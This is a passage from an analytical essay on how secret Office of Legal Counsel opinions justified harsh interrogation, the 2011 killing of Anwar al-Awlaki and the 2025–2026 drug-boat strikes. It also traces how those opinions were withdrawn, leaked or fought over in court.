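These lawyers maintained their objections, which were mostly legal ones that OLC could have answered. Yoo signed his opinion anyway. Because OLC's advice binds the executive branch, the working group's report of April 2003 kept the contested reasoning about presidential power. The judge advocates may have had more influence on policy, since Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved 24 techniques for Guantánamo that month and left out the harshest ones the group had considered. The public saw the objections only in July 2005, after Senator Lindsey Graham obtained them.

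### Goldsmith, the leak and footnote 8

Jack Goldsmith took over OLC in October 2003. In December he told the Pentagon's General Counsel, William Haynes, that he was reviewing the March opinion and that the Pentagon should not rely on it "for any purpose". The Justice Department (2005) confirmed this in a letter. He let the Pentagon keep using Rumsfeld's 24 techniques. Nobody had leaked the March opinion, so publicity can't explain his decision. The lawyers found the error in their own review and acted on it within nine months of the opinion.

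The first August 2002 opinion contained the same test, and it lasted until it leaked to the press. In early June 2004, soon after the abuse of prisoners in Iraq became public, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post reported on the administration's legal reasoning. The White House was then in the middle of a re-election campaign, according to an introduction to the memos from Oxford University Press. Within about two weeks, Gonzales called parts of the opinion "irrelevant and unnecessary", and the Deputy Attorney General, James Comey, told reporters, "We're scrubbing the whole thing." Goldsmith withdrew the opinion that month and resigned. His December decision suggests that he might have withdrawn it without the leak, but he had not done so in the six months before the leak.

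Daniel Levin, the acting head of OLC, signed the replacement on 30 December 2004, and the office published it the same day. Levin rejected the organ-failure test in the Justice Department's *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (2004). He explained that the health statutes list severe pain as a possible sign of a dangerous condition but do not define it. He also concluded that severe physical suffering can be torture even without severe pain, if it is intense and lasts long enough. The department's Criminal Division reviewed and agreed with his analysis.

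Levin dropped the sections on presidential power and criminal defences without calling them wrong. He said they were unnecessary because the President had ordered Americans not to torture anyone. On 15 January 2009, five days before President Bush left office, OLC formally disowned the claim that Congress could not regulate wartime interrogation.

The most consequential passage was footnote 8, in which Levin wrote that OLC had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did "not believe that any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standard. The public reasoning had changed, but the secret approvals of particular techniques remained in place. A rough equivalent in the hypothetical targeting program would be to lower the required certainty from 0.95 to 0.90, recommend a batch of trucks, return the setting to 0.95, and announce that every truck in the batch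 still qualified. An auditor who checked only the setting would think someone had fixed the problem.

On 10 May 2005 Steven Bradbury, who was then running OLC, signed two new secret opinions for the CIA. In the first, the Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2005), he accepted that Levin's opinion controlled his analysis but still found that the individual techniques, including waterboarding, would not violate the statute. In the second he reached the same conclusion about using them in combination. A third secret opinion, dated 30 May, dealt with the Convention's separate article on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Six days after signing the first two, Bradbury also issued a memorandum on best practices for OLC opinions.

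Bradbury signed another opinion in July 2007, on the Geneva Conventions and two statutes. Congress had banned cruel treatment of detainees in 2005, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2006 that a basic Geneva protection covered the conflict with al Qaeda. The list of techniques had shrunk to six and no longer included the waterboard. In July 2008 Attorney General Michael Mukasey told Congress that Bradbury's analysis was "correct and sound".

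On 22 January 2009, his third day in office, President Obama issued an executive order barring officials from relying on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009, according to the Office of Professional Responsibility's *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009). Because the order covered every opinion from that period, Obama did not need to find an error in any of them. The order also limited interrogators to the techniques in the Army's field manual.

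### Misconduct, poor judgement and the pressure of 2002

The Office of Professional Responsibility, the Justice Department's ethics office, opened its investigation in October 2004, after Congressman Frank Wolf asked for one, and finished in July 2009. It found that the errors in the first August opinion consistently favoured a permissive reading of the statute. It concluded that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct by failing to give "thorough, candid, and objective" advice, and planned to refer them to their state bars, which could have disciplined them.

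Margolis, a career official, had for years made the final decision on such findings against former department lawyers. Mukasey and Filip (2009), the Attorney General and his deputy, noted in a letter the day before they left office that he had done so under administrations of both parties. In January 2010 he overruled the ethics office. He reasoned that a finding of misconduct requires a lawyer to have broken a known and unambiguous obligation, and that the investigators had not identified one. He also noted that they had changed their argument. In a draft they had claimed that no authority supported borrowing a phrase from an unrelated statute. In the final report they accepted that lawyers do this, but still called this particular borrowing unreasonable.

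Margolis said that his decision was not an endorsement of the opinions. According to Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010), he found that the two men had shown "poor judgment" and thought it a "close question" whether Yoo had given bad advice intentionally or recklessly. Balkinization's *Justice Department Will Not Punish Yoo* (2010), a critical post on a law blog, also emphasised that the decision was not an endorsement. Margolis thought the ethics office had held the lawyers to too high a standard, but he did not claim that they had met the standard the public should expect.

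The investigators attached four texts on lawyers' duties to their report, and these help explain his difficulty. Two were general rules of the District of Columbia bar. The other two were specific to OLC: the principles of nineteen former OLC lawyers, from December 2004, and Bradbury's best practices, from May 2005. Both came after Yoo and Bybee had finished their work. Those who want shared review and written standards can fairly argue that misconduct would be easier to prove today.

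Defenders of the 2002 opinions start with the circumstances in which they were written. Mukasey called the first opinion a "slovenly mistake", but he and Filip complained that the ethics office had judged it "seemingly without any consideration of the context" or of the time available. Al Qaeda had killed thousands of people less than a year earlier. Bybee cited March 2002 testimony by the Director of Central Intelligence that al Qaeda had several attacks planned at once and cells in place to carry them out. He also cited Jose Padilla, who was detained that spring over an alleged plot to explode a radioactive device. Officials said they had tracked Padilla partly through interrogations. A lawyer's wrongful refusal of permission might have led to another attack. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued instead that a legal adviser was right to analyse the statute and leave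 morality and policy to others. Bybee added that many senior officials had reviewed the opinions and agreed with them.

The threat explains why officials wanted a permissive answer and is a good reason to judge the lawyers' motives less harshly, but it does much less to excuse their legal reasoning. OLC had about three months between the CIA's request and the opinions, whereas Levin, with far less urgency, needed about six to write the replacement. Anyone who reads the health statutes closely can see the mistake about them. Yoo had another seven months before he repeated the same test for the military, and by then he was no longer advising on one prisoner thought to know of an imminent attack.

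Bybee's point about senior reviewers counts more against the review system than in his favor. Yoo and Patrick Philbin, both deputies, worked on the first August opinion, and Bybee signed it as head of the office. The former OLC lawyers later recommended clearance by two deputies, but at least two had been involved in 2002, and OLC still issued the opinion with the organ-failure test.

### Did the system correct itself?

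Many people thought so at the time. Dorf (2005), a law professor, called Levin's opinion "fair-minded and reasonable" and welcomed it as an important step towards restoring OLC's integrity. The praise was fair for the opinion he could read, but he could not have known which conclusions footnote 8 protected, because they were secret.

The time that each opinion stood varied widely:

| Opinion | Recipient | What ended it | Time in force |
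|---|---|---|---|
| Torture statute, August 2002 | White House | Goldsmith withdrew it after the leak, June 2004 | 22 months |
| Techniques for Abu Zubaydah, August 2002 | CIA | Bradbury replaced it, May 2005 | 33 months |
| Military interrogation, March 2003 | Pentagon | Goldsmith told the Pentagon not to rely on it, December 2003 | 9 months |
| Three opinions on techniques, May 2005 | CIA | Obama's order, January 2009 | 44 months |
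| Geneva Conventions and related statutes, July 2007 | CIA | Obama's order, January 2009 | 18 months |

None of OLC's own corrections clearly changed what CIA interrogators did. The interrogators last waterboarded a prisoner in March 2003, nine months before Goldsmith's first withdrawal and more than a year before the leak. OLC approved the technique again in 2005, so the CIA's restraint was not due to a legal prohibition. The Senate committee dates the last use of any harsh technique to November 2007, more than a year before Obama's order. The clearest outside pressure came from Congress and the Supreme Court, and the shorter list followed their decisions of 2005 and 2006. The legal permission remained until a new President removed it by executive order, almost six and a half years after Bybee signed the first opinions.

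Supporters of executive control can claim some of this as evidence for their view, since an election brought in the leader who ended the program. But voters also had a chance to change leaders in November 2004, when they had seen one August opinion but not its classified companion. The Pentagon's opinion stayed secret until April 2008, and was released only after the American Civil Liberties Union had challenged the secrecy in court. The Federation of American Scientists' *2003 OLC Memo on Interrogation Declassified* argued that officials had classified the opinion to avoid controversy, and that for years no oversight body, in Congress or elsewhere, had been able to find and correct the abuse.

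The ethics investigators also had trouble getting the record, although they worked in the same department. Officials told them that most of Yoo's emails, and Philbin's from the weeks when OLC finished the August opinions, had been deleted and could not be recovered. Former Attorney General John Ashcroft declined an interview, and David Addington, who had been the Vice President's counsel, never answered their requests. The investigators learned of the third May 2005 opinion only in August 2007, possibly because a junior lawyer gave it to them by accident.

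The opinions did little harm to the careers of the lawyers who wrote them. By the time of the leak, Bybee was a federal appeals judge and Yoo had returned to university teaching. Haynes, who had received the military opinion, left for the private sector in 2008 as the Pentagon's longest-serving General Counsel, according to The Washington Times (2008). Margolis's decision kept Yoo and Bybee from being referred to their bars, and Holder's promise protected interrogators who had stayed within the advice. Goldsmith resigned the same month he withdrew the first opinion. The prisoners suffered most, and the CIA had treated some of them in ways its own lawyers had not described to OLC.

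## The secret memo on killing Anwar al-Awlaki

Thirteen months after President Obama barred officials from relying on the interrogation opinions, his OLC secretly advised that the CIA could lawfully kill an American citizen. Anwar al-Awlaki, a cleric with American and Yemeni citizenship, had become a leader of al Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP), which formed in early 2009. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia summarised the evidence against him in *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014). On Christmas Day 2009, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner carrying 289 passengers to Detroit. Over the next few months, he told FBI agents that al-Awlaki had approved the attack and instructed him to carry it out over American soil.

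### Two opinions in five months

David Barron, then acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), signed both opinions. In OLC's *Lethal Operation Against Shaykh Anwar Aulaqi* (2010), dated 19 February, he wrote that a decision-maker "could reasonably conclude" that a CIA strike in Yemen would violate neither the presidential order against assassination nor al-Awlaki's constitutional rights as a citizen. The opinion confirmed advice that OLC had already given orally. That month, according to a later letter from Attorney General Eric Holder, the administration told the congressional oversight committees that it had approved lethal force against al-Awlaki.

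The government has blacked out more than half of the February opinion, and what remains does not mention the federal law against killing Americans abroad. The emptywheel post *The NYT Grants David Barron and Marty Lederman a Mulligan* relays a New York Times account that Barron and his colleague Marty Lederman later read a blog post arguing that the killing would break that law. They decided they needed to write a more thorough opinion, and Barron signed the 41-page result on 16 July. If the CIA had found al-Awlaki that spring, it could have killed him based on advice that apparently did not address the most relevant criminal statute.

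### From the murder statute to the Constitution

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of Federal Criminal Laws and the Constitution to Contemplated Lethal Operations* (2010) begins its legal analysis with section 1119 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime for one American to kill another in a foreign country. Section 1119 borrows its definitions from the ordinary murder and manslaughter statutes, which forbid only "unlawful" killing. Barron argued that "unlawful" excludes killings the law has traditionally justified. He also found no sign that Congress had soldiers or CIA officers in mind when it passed section 1119 in 1994. Congress was responding to a case in which an American suspected of murdering an American teacher in South Korea had returned home, and prosecutors had no law under which to charge him.

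Barron relied on the public authority doctrine, under which officials do not commit a crime by doing what the law authorises. He cited the Supreme Court's example, from *Nardone v. United States* (1937), of a police officer who may break the speed limit to chase a suspect. He acknowledged in a footnote that the same decision applied a wiretapping ban to federal agents, so lawyers must study each statute separately. In war, the doctrine protects a soldier who kills an enemy fighter within the rules but not one who kills a prisoner. Barron extended it to the CIA in a passage that remains partly secret. He reasoned that CIA officers could face prosecution under another country's law but would not violate the law of war merely because they were not soldiers.

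Next Barron needed a legal basis for treating al-Awlaki as an enemy in war. In 2001 Congress authorised force against the organisations that had carried out the September 11 attacks. AQAP did not exist then, so Barron argued that it was either part of al Qaeda or an "associated" force fighting alongside it. The authorisation does not mention associated forces. On citizenship, he relied on *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Supreme Court decided that the military could detain an American captured with the Taliban. He argued that killing enemy fighters, like detaining them, is an ordinary part of war. Some scholars thought the war could not extend to a country with as little fighting as Yemen. Barron cited them, admitted that there was little precedent either way, and concluded that the answer depended on the facts of each operation.

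The conditions about capture and imminence come from the Constitution. Barron accepted that the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take a life without due process, and the Fourth, which forbids unreasonable seizures, probably protected al-Awlaki in Yemen. His Fifth Amendment analysis used the balancing test from *Hamdi*, which weighs the individual's interest against the government's interest and the burden of providing more process. He concluded that the government owed al-Awlaki no further process if he posed a "continued and imminent threat", the highest intelligence officials had reviewed the evidence, capture was infeasible, and the agencies kept checking whether capture had become feasible. His Fourth Amendment analysis drew on *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), which lets police shoot a fleeing suspect who threatens serious physical harm. He conceded that the government did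 not know precisely when al-Awlaki's attacks would occur, so "imminent" could not have meant that an attack was about to happen.

*Hamdi* is the weakest support in this part of the argument. The leading opinion excused the military from giving a hearing at capture because a detainee could have one later, which is impossible for someone who has been killed. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, objected that a ruling on detaining an American from a battlefield could not justify killing suspects anywhere in the world. Barron's best answer is that no army gives an enemy commander a hearing before attacking him. American pilots deliberately shot down the plane carrying the Japanese admiral Isoroku Yamamoto in the Second World War. But nobody doubted that Yamamoto was an enemy commander, whereas al-Awlaki's father wanted a court to examine the government's case against his son.

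Much of Barron's conclusion therefore depended on facts from the Pentagon, the CIA and other intelligence agencies:

| Step | What Barron took from the agencies |
|---|---|
| Section 1119 covers only unlawful killings | Nothing; he relied on the statute and its history |
| The strike would be a lawful act of war | The Pentagon would call off a strike if expected civilian deaths were disproportionate, and would accept a surrender |
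| The 2001 authorisation covers al-Awlaki | He was a leader of AQAP, which was part of al Qaeda or fought beside it |
| The war extends to Yemen | AQAP had an organised presence there and planned attacks from it |
| Capture is infeasible | Both agencies preferred capture but could not achieve it at the time |
| The threat is imminent | Senior officials had judged that he was continually planning attacks |
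| The Fourth and Fifth Amendments permit the strike | His role in AQAP, the threat he posed and the infeasibility of capture |

Barron repeatedly wrote that he was relying on facts "represented to us", and the government has never released the part of the opinion that contains most of them. The First Amendment Coalition, which obtained the February opinion through a lawsuit, thought the Justice Department had accepted the CIA's account at face value. There is good evidence from outside the CIA on the Detroit plot, since Abdulmutallab spoke to the FBI and implicated al-Awlaki again when he pleaded guilty in October 2011. The public has no comparable evidence on whether anyone could have captured al-Awlaki.

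### How the reasoning became public

Al-Awlaki's father, Nasser, sued in August 2010 after hearing that his son was on a kill list. He asked the court to forbid the killing unless his son posed a "concrete, specific, and imminent threat to life" that only lethal force could stop. According to the ACLU's *Court Dismisses Targeted Killing Case On Procedural Grounds Without Addressing Merits*, he also wanted the government to disclose its standard for putting citizens on such lists. Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case that December in *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010). A parent may sue for an adult child as a "next friend" only if the child cannot go to court himself and the parent is truly dedicated to his interests. As Georgetown Law's *al-Aulaqi v. Obama* (2010) explains, the judge thought the father had shown neither. Bates also held that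 the Constitution leaves some such decisions to the political branches.

Opinio Juris' *The Hole in the Heart of Judge Bates' Al-Aulaqi Decision* (2010) argued that the ruling gave the President an unreviewable power to kill Americans, because people who don't know they are on a list can't surrender. A reader replied that later courts might confine the decision to its facts. Al-Awlaki's father did not appeal.

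On 30 September 2011 American drones killed al-Awlaki, another American named Samir Khan and at least two other people in a vehicle in northern Yemen. Two weeks later another drone strike killed at least seven people at an open-air café, including al-Awlaki's 16-year-old son Abdulrahman, also an American citizen, but its reported target survived. Holder later said that the United States had not targeted Khan or the son. Nasser al-Awlaki and Khan's mother sued the responsible officials for damages. Judge Collyer found the question hard, but dismissed the case in April 2014 because precedent did not allow such a suit. Neither of the father's lawsuits produced a ruling on whether Barron was right.

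The reasoning came out through the Freedom of Information Act instead. Two New York Times reporters and the ACLU requested OLC's opinions, and at first the office mostly refused to say whether any existed. Meanwhile, officials were defending the strikes in speeches, which the trial judge, Colleen McMahon, called "an extensive public relations campaign". She still ruled for the government in January 2013.

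A few weeks later someone leaked the Justice Department's *Lawfulness of a Lethal Operation Directed Against a U.S. Citizen* (2011) to NBC News. This 16-page white paper summarised the legal case without naming al-Awlaki, and the department officially released it within days. On 7 February John Brennan, the nominee for CIA director, told senators that OLC's advice "establishes the legal boundaries within which we can operate".

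In *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014), the Second Circuit agreed that the government had properly classified the July opinion. But it held that the government had waived secrecy for the legal analysis by publishing nearly all of the reasoning and citing OLC's advice as its authority. Judge Jon Newman rejected the government's warning that agencies would stop consulting OLC if its advice could become public, writing, "We need not fear that OLC will lack for clients."

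The ruling gives later governments a reason to say less, because the judges could not have found a waiver if officials had refused to discuss the legal case for the killing. The decision also left the factual section of the opinion secret, and in October 2015 the same court let the department withhold other documents, according to Limb (2019), in *New York Times Co. v. United States Department of Justice*.

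Obama had nominated Barron to a federal appeals court, and the First Amendment Coalition credits the release partly to members of Congress who threatened to block him unless they got access to the opinion. The Senate confirmed him in May 2014, a month before the opinion was made public. Senators had no such leverage over Bybee because he became a judge before his interrogation opinions leaked.

Barron argued in the July opinion that the officials' internal review, together with the other conditions, was all the process the Constitution required. When the court released the opinion on 23 June, the Los Angeles Times (2014) reported, inaccurately, that he had approved killing a citizen without due process. His actual claim is more limited and easier to defend, but it leaves the judgement entirely to the executive.

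### A narrow opinion that sets no minimum

There is a strong case that the July opinion was careful and limited. Barron wrote about one named man in one country, and said he was not addressing strikes elsewhere. Congress had authorised the war, so he did not need to claim, as Bybee had, that the President could override a criminal statute. The threat also seems to have lasted, since Obama later said that al-Awlaki helped oversee a 2010 plot to bomb two cargo planes bound for the United States. Holder wrote in May 2013 that the United States had specifically targeted and killed only one American citizen, so by his account officials had not used the reasoning to target and kill another.

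But Barron said only that the facts he had been given were enough. He expressly declined to decide whether all of them were necessary, so his opinion does not establish what would be unlawful. A later lawyer could approve a strike on weaker facts without contradicting him, for example where the agencies had made less effort to consider capture.

The Justice Department was already generalising from the memo before al-Awlaki died. In May 2011 it wrote a separate white paper for the CIA, *Legality of a Lethal Operation by the Central Intelligence Agency* (2011). VICE News, which obtained the paper, reported that it covered strikes in Yemen on any US citizen whom senior officials reasonably judged to be a senior leader of al Qaeda or an associated force. The leaked white paper, from that November, covered such citizens in any foreign country outside the main areas of fighting. Barron had relied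 on a review by the "highest officers in the Intelligence Community", but the November paper required only the judgement of "an informed, high-level official".

Under that paper's definition of "imminent", the government did not need clear evidence that a specific attack would take place in the immediate future. The department argued that if the United States had to wait until plotters like the September 11 hijackers had finished preparing, it would have too little time to stop them. That is a real difficulty, but if a person who is always plotting always poses an imminent threat, the condition adds little to the claim that he is an operational leader. Al-Awlaki's father had asked the court to require a specific threat, but no judge ever chose between the two standards. The standard for "infeasible" was flexible too. According to Truthdig's *DOJ Memo Outlines Legal Case for Drone Strikes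 on Americans*, officials could count capture as infeasible if it posed an "undue risk" to American personnel.

These conditions are hard to express as a legal setting because they can change from week to week. The drones killed al-Awlaki more than 14 months after Barron signed the July opinion. In the hypothetical targeting program, a name added in July 2010 would still have been on the list that day, even if no one had reconsidered capture. Holder said that senior officials did reassess capture before the strike. To preserve that safeguard, the program would need entries that expire unless a person renews them.

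### Better craft, but no later correction

Barron's opinions stayed secret about twice as long as Bybee's first one. The public waited almost four years for the July opinion and about four and a half for the February one. According to Holder, the administration briefed the congressional oversight committees on its legal case before the strike, but those briefings were secret too.

The July opinion is much better legal work than the interrogation memos. Barron cited scholars and judges who disagreed with him, admitted where precedent was thin, and quoted the steel seizure case that Bybee had ignored. He and Lederman also seem to have revisited the murder statute because of an outside critic's argument, which is good evidence that even secret legal work can benefit from public debate. But Barron depended on his clients for facts much as Bybee had, and the CIA had given Bybee inaccurate facts.

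OLC has not publicly withdrawn either opinion. It later put both on a list of memos "not selected for publication", as emptywheel's *DOJ Places David Barron's Anwar Awlaki Memos* noted. The list came with a general notice that such memos "may not reflect the Office's current views". When Goldsmith and Obama cancelled the interrogation opinions, they could prevent the government from relying on them to interrogate other prisoners. But by the time anyone outside the government could challenge Barron's reasoning in detail, al-Awlaki had been dead for more than a year.

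## The boat-strike opinion and pressure on military lawyers since 2025

Barron's July 2010 opinion concerned one man, and Congress had authorised the war he was accused of joining. In 2025 OLC approved lethal force against a range of drug cartels, although Congress had not authorised war against them. On 2 September American forces destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The administration accused them of smuggling drugs and has kept attacking boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific.

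By mid-November 2025, 20 strikes had killed at least 80 people, according to Bedigan's *Secret DOJ Memo That Green-Lights US ‘Drug Boat’ Strikes*. A New York Times count that the ACLU (2026) cited in court had reached 196 deaths by 27 May 2026. That June, Common Dreams, a progressive news site, cited The Intercept's count of 66 strikes and 215 deaths in its coverage of a court hearing. By 30 September, the total was 70 strikes and at least 234 deaths, according to the same site's *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*.

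### What OLC reportedly concluded

The opinion is still classified. Members of Congress and their staffs were allowed to read it in mid-November 2025. The public knows about it from some of those readers, unnamed officials and court papers.

OLC reportedly concluded that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels. Legally, a state is in an armed conflict with a non-state group when the group is organised and the fighting is intense enough. Soldiers may then kill the group's fighters without first trying to arrest them. OLC also reportedly relied on collective self-defence, the right to help another state that is under attack, because cartels use violence against governments allied with the United States.

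The OLC opinion justifies the boat strikes differently than the President does in public. He has claimed that every boat carries enough drugs to kill 25,000 Americans. Officials familiar with the opinion told The Intercept (2025) that OLC relied instead on the theory that drug sales pay for the cartels' fighting. Under that theory, the cargo is the military target, and the crew die because they are on board.

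All of this is disputed. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the Air Force, explained the supporters' case in a podcast quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*. He said traffickers may not want to kill their customers but do want to make addicts of them, "so they are intending harm". According to the same article, the opinion also refers to an argument that cocaine and fentanyl could count as chemical weapons. These arguments concern the harm drugs do, but the legal test concerns organised fighting, and the cartels' gunmen mostly fight rivals and Latin American governments. Collective self-defence might fill that gap, but a state normally has to ask for help before another can fight on its behalf. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in a separate lawsuit, dozens of foreign governments, including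 close allies, have condemned the strikes.

The cargo argument has more precedent. The United States has long claimed a right to destroy property that finances an enemy's war, though many states disagree. In 2015 it bombed trucks carrying oil for the Islamic State, after dropping leaflets that told the drivers to run. But if the drugs are the target, the military should be checking for drugs. Senator Tim Kaine has said that officials briefing Congress did not list the presence of drugs on board among the targeting criteria.

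A lawsuit from November 2026 describes the kind of strike such a check might catch, if its allegations are true. Ecuadorian fishermen say that two drones from an American-operated ship hit their boat near the Galápagos on 17 March, hours after Ecuador's navy had inspected it and found nothing illicit. International Business Times' *Ecuadorian Fishermen Sue US for $5 Million Over Alleged Drone Strike* (2026) notes that no court has found the United States responsible and that Human Rights Watch could not establish who launched the drones.

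### The President's word as evidence

According to Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes*, the New York Times reported that the opinion is about 40 pages long and opens with a lengthy account of White House claims, including that the cartels are deliberately trying to kill Americans. The New Republic's *Trump Boat Bombings Darken as Secret Memo Reveals Holes in Legal Case* reports that OLC's lawyers used the White House's own declarations as their key evidence that an armed conflict exists. *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (Watzel 2026), a sworn statement by an OLC official, partly supports this account. Watzel confirmed that staff of the National Security Council or other agencies supplied the facts, and that the lawyers attached a statement of them to the opinion.

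OLC always depends on its clients for facts. The CIA and the Pentagon told Barron what al-Awlaki had done, and he then worked out for himself whether the law of war applied. Whether an armed conflict exists is a legal question that depends on how organised a group is and how much fighting there has been. If OLC accepted the President's declaration on that question, it let its client decide the central legal issue. The White House had asked for the advice and supplied the claims, and under the February 2025 executive order the President's reading of the law already bound the lawyers.

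A respectable argument for deferring to the president is that presidents see more intelligence than lawyers do. In the *Prize Cases* of 1863, the Supreme Court also left it to President Lincoln to judge whether the Confederate rebellion called for a military response. But by then both sides had armies in the field, and anyone could see that they were at war.

Deference also makes the opinion broad. The Intercept reports that the list of designated groups is an attachment. The ACLU's *FOIA Request* (2025) quotes a CNN report that OLC's reasoning covers "a broad range of cartels", including some that the administration had not designated as terrorist organisations. It also quotes the President's claim that the cartels' affiliates are "unlawful combatants". One senator called the opinion "broad enough to authorize just about anything", according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s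 Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*.

### Summer advice, September memo

Press reports and court papers seem to conflict on whether OLC acted before the first strike. According to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ memo says US troops safe from prosecution over smuggling boat strikes*, the administration sought the opinion in July 2025. A report quoted in Techdirt's *DOJ Memo Says It Won’t Prosecute US Troops* describes an opinion "drawn up in the summer". But the memo is dated 5 September, three days after the first strike.

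Watzel's declaration reconciles most of this. OLC gave its advice "several weeks" before it finished the memo, at a meeting with senior lawyers from the White House Counsel's Office, the National Security Council and three other agencies. The memo recorded that advice and explained its reasoning in more detail. Officials therefore had legal advice, but not a finished written opinion, before anyone died.

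The declaration leaves some doubt about the order of events. Watzel relied partly on what other officials told him. He swore that the advice came before the President's decision to use force, but he dated neither the meeting nor the decision, and press reports place a presidential directive on the cartels in July. Nobody outside the government can check whether the written reasons match what the lawyers said at the meeting. OLC finished this memo after the strikes had begun, so it was partly the kind of after-the-fact advice that the nineteen former OLC lawyers had warned against in 2004. In the first attack, a second strike killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage, according to Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama*, although the law protects shipwrecked people from attack even in war.

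The timing also affects how well the opinion protects personnel. OLC reportedly concluded that those who take part in the strikes would not be exposed to prosecution. This is the "golden shield" described earlier, and it best protects people who relied on official advice before they acted. The crews on 2 September could have relied only on the oral advice, as their commanders relayed it. Protection for attacks on boats also may not cover killing survivors in the water.

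Most of the people the boat-strike opinion protects have probably never seen it. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) told the court that four physical copies exist and that the Pentagon holds one. A pilot or a drone operator has to rely on a superior's account of what OLC approved.

### The fight over "working law"

The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights asked for the opinion in October 2025 and sued on 9 December. The government refused to release any of it, arguing that parts were classified and that legal privileges protected the rest. Watzel warned that if courts forced OLC to publish its advice, officials might ask for "less detailed oral advice" or hesitate to ask at all. An appeals court had rejected a similar warning in the al-Awlaki case in 2014.

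The main dispute was whether the memo was still only advice. Under the Freedom of Information Act, an agency may usually withhold advice it received before a decision, but not its "working law", the rules it actually follows. The plaintiffs cited congressional testimony by General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and by Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General. In July, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) replied that the President had decided to use force and that legal advice was "only one of many inputs into that decision".

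The government is right that OLC gave permission and did not order the strikes. But the President's decision to attack does not tell an officer which attacks are lawful, and the Pentagon had OLC's memo for that.

On 30 September 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as "its effective law and policy governing the boat strikes", according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). Officials had repeatedly cited the memo in public, "and it only", as setting the legal limits. Engelmayer therefore rejected two of the privileges, those for internal deliberations and lawyer-client communications. *Judge orders Trump DOJ to produce boat strikes memo* (Klasfeld, 2026) reported that he gave the government two weeks to hand over the memo for his private review.

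Engelmayer left open whether a third privilege, for advice to the President and his close advisers, applied to the memo. This privilege can cover a whole document, even after the President has made his decision, but it depends partly on how widely the White House has shared the document. Engelmayer therefore ordered the government to tell him who had received the memo, when and why. On 8 October the government asked him to reconsider, accusing him of a "misapprehension of the law" (Kalmbacher 2026, *'Misapprehension of the law'*), and he suspended that part of the order while he considered the request.

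On 27 October he lifted the suspension and gave the government 14 days to answer. ABC Color's *Un juez de EE.UU. exige aclarar quién accedió al informe* (2026) reported that the answer would go to him, not to the plaintiffs or the public. The government filed a second declaration by Watzel and another brief on 10 November. Engelmayer issued an order about the declaration on 17 November, and the government replied the next day. As of that reply, the ACLU's list of filings showed no decision on whether the public may read the memo.

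This privilege gives an administration a reason to keep its legal advice from the people who must follow it. If the Pentagon had sent the memo to every judge advocate advising on the strikes, those officers could have checked their orders against it, but the government would have had a weaker claim that the memo was confidential advice to the President. Its best chance of keeping the memo secret now depends on how few people have read it.

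The delay matters more here than it did with al-Awlaki. He had been dead for more than two years when a court released Barron's reasoning. The boat strikes continued during the lawsuit, so earlier publication might have let critics and courts test the theory before the strikes killed more people.

### The Venezuela opinion came out within weeks

In January 2026 the administration did release a redacted version of another opinion, on the planned operation to seize Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Just Security called the release surprising. OLC had sent the opinion to the National Security Council's legal adviser on 23 December 2025, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law, and American forces captured Maduro in early January.

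Both opinions advised White House national security lawyers before a military operation, and both involved classified facts. The government could have claimed the same privileges for the Venezuela opinion. Watzel would reply that OLC publishes advice when its clients agree, and that a court order is different because clients can't count on being able to refuse disclosure. That distinction is fair, but it leaves the choice to the client, so an administration can publish the opinions that help it and withhold the others. The quick release of the Venezuela opinion also suggests that OLC can remove secret facts from a recent opinion on the use of force and still leave an argument that outsiders can assess.

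Readers soon found a passage on page 12 that bore on the boat strikes. In it, OLC stated that the law of armed conflict permits the death of civilians who take part in hostilities "by assisting in war-sustaining activities". Because outsiders could read this statement, they could challenge it, and Just Security pointed out that the lawyers cited no authority for it. The American claim about an enemy's finances had mainly concerned property, such as the oil in those trucks. If helping an enemy earn money counts as taking part in the fighting, the rule could reach drivers and dock workers as well as smugglers.

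### Gaiser's lost judgeship

In November 2026 President Trump nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, who leads OLC, as a federal judge in Dallas. The same month the Legal Accountability Center, a watchdog group, filed a bar complaint against him. The group accused him of failing to exercise independent judgement and of giving legal cover for unlawful killings, according to Truthout. The group also objected to an OLC opinion that the Presidential Records Act, which governs the preservation of White House papers, is unconstitutional.

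According to the complaint, Gaiser signed the boat-strike memo. Watzel, who has read the memo, swore that a Deputy Assistant Attorney General, a rank below Gaiser, signed it. His sworn account is the better evidence of who signed, though Gaiser ran the office when it issued the memo. Truthout reports that the complaint puts the memo at 49 pages, while the press reports put it at about 40. The attached statement of facts might account for the difference.

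The complaint must identify an unambiguous duty that the lawyer broke, the same requirement that defeated the case against Yoo and Bybee. Also, a bar investigator who can't read the memo can't judge whether its reasoning was honest.

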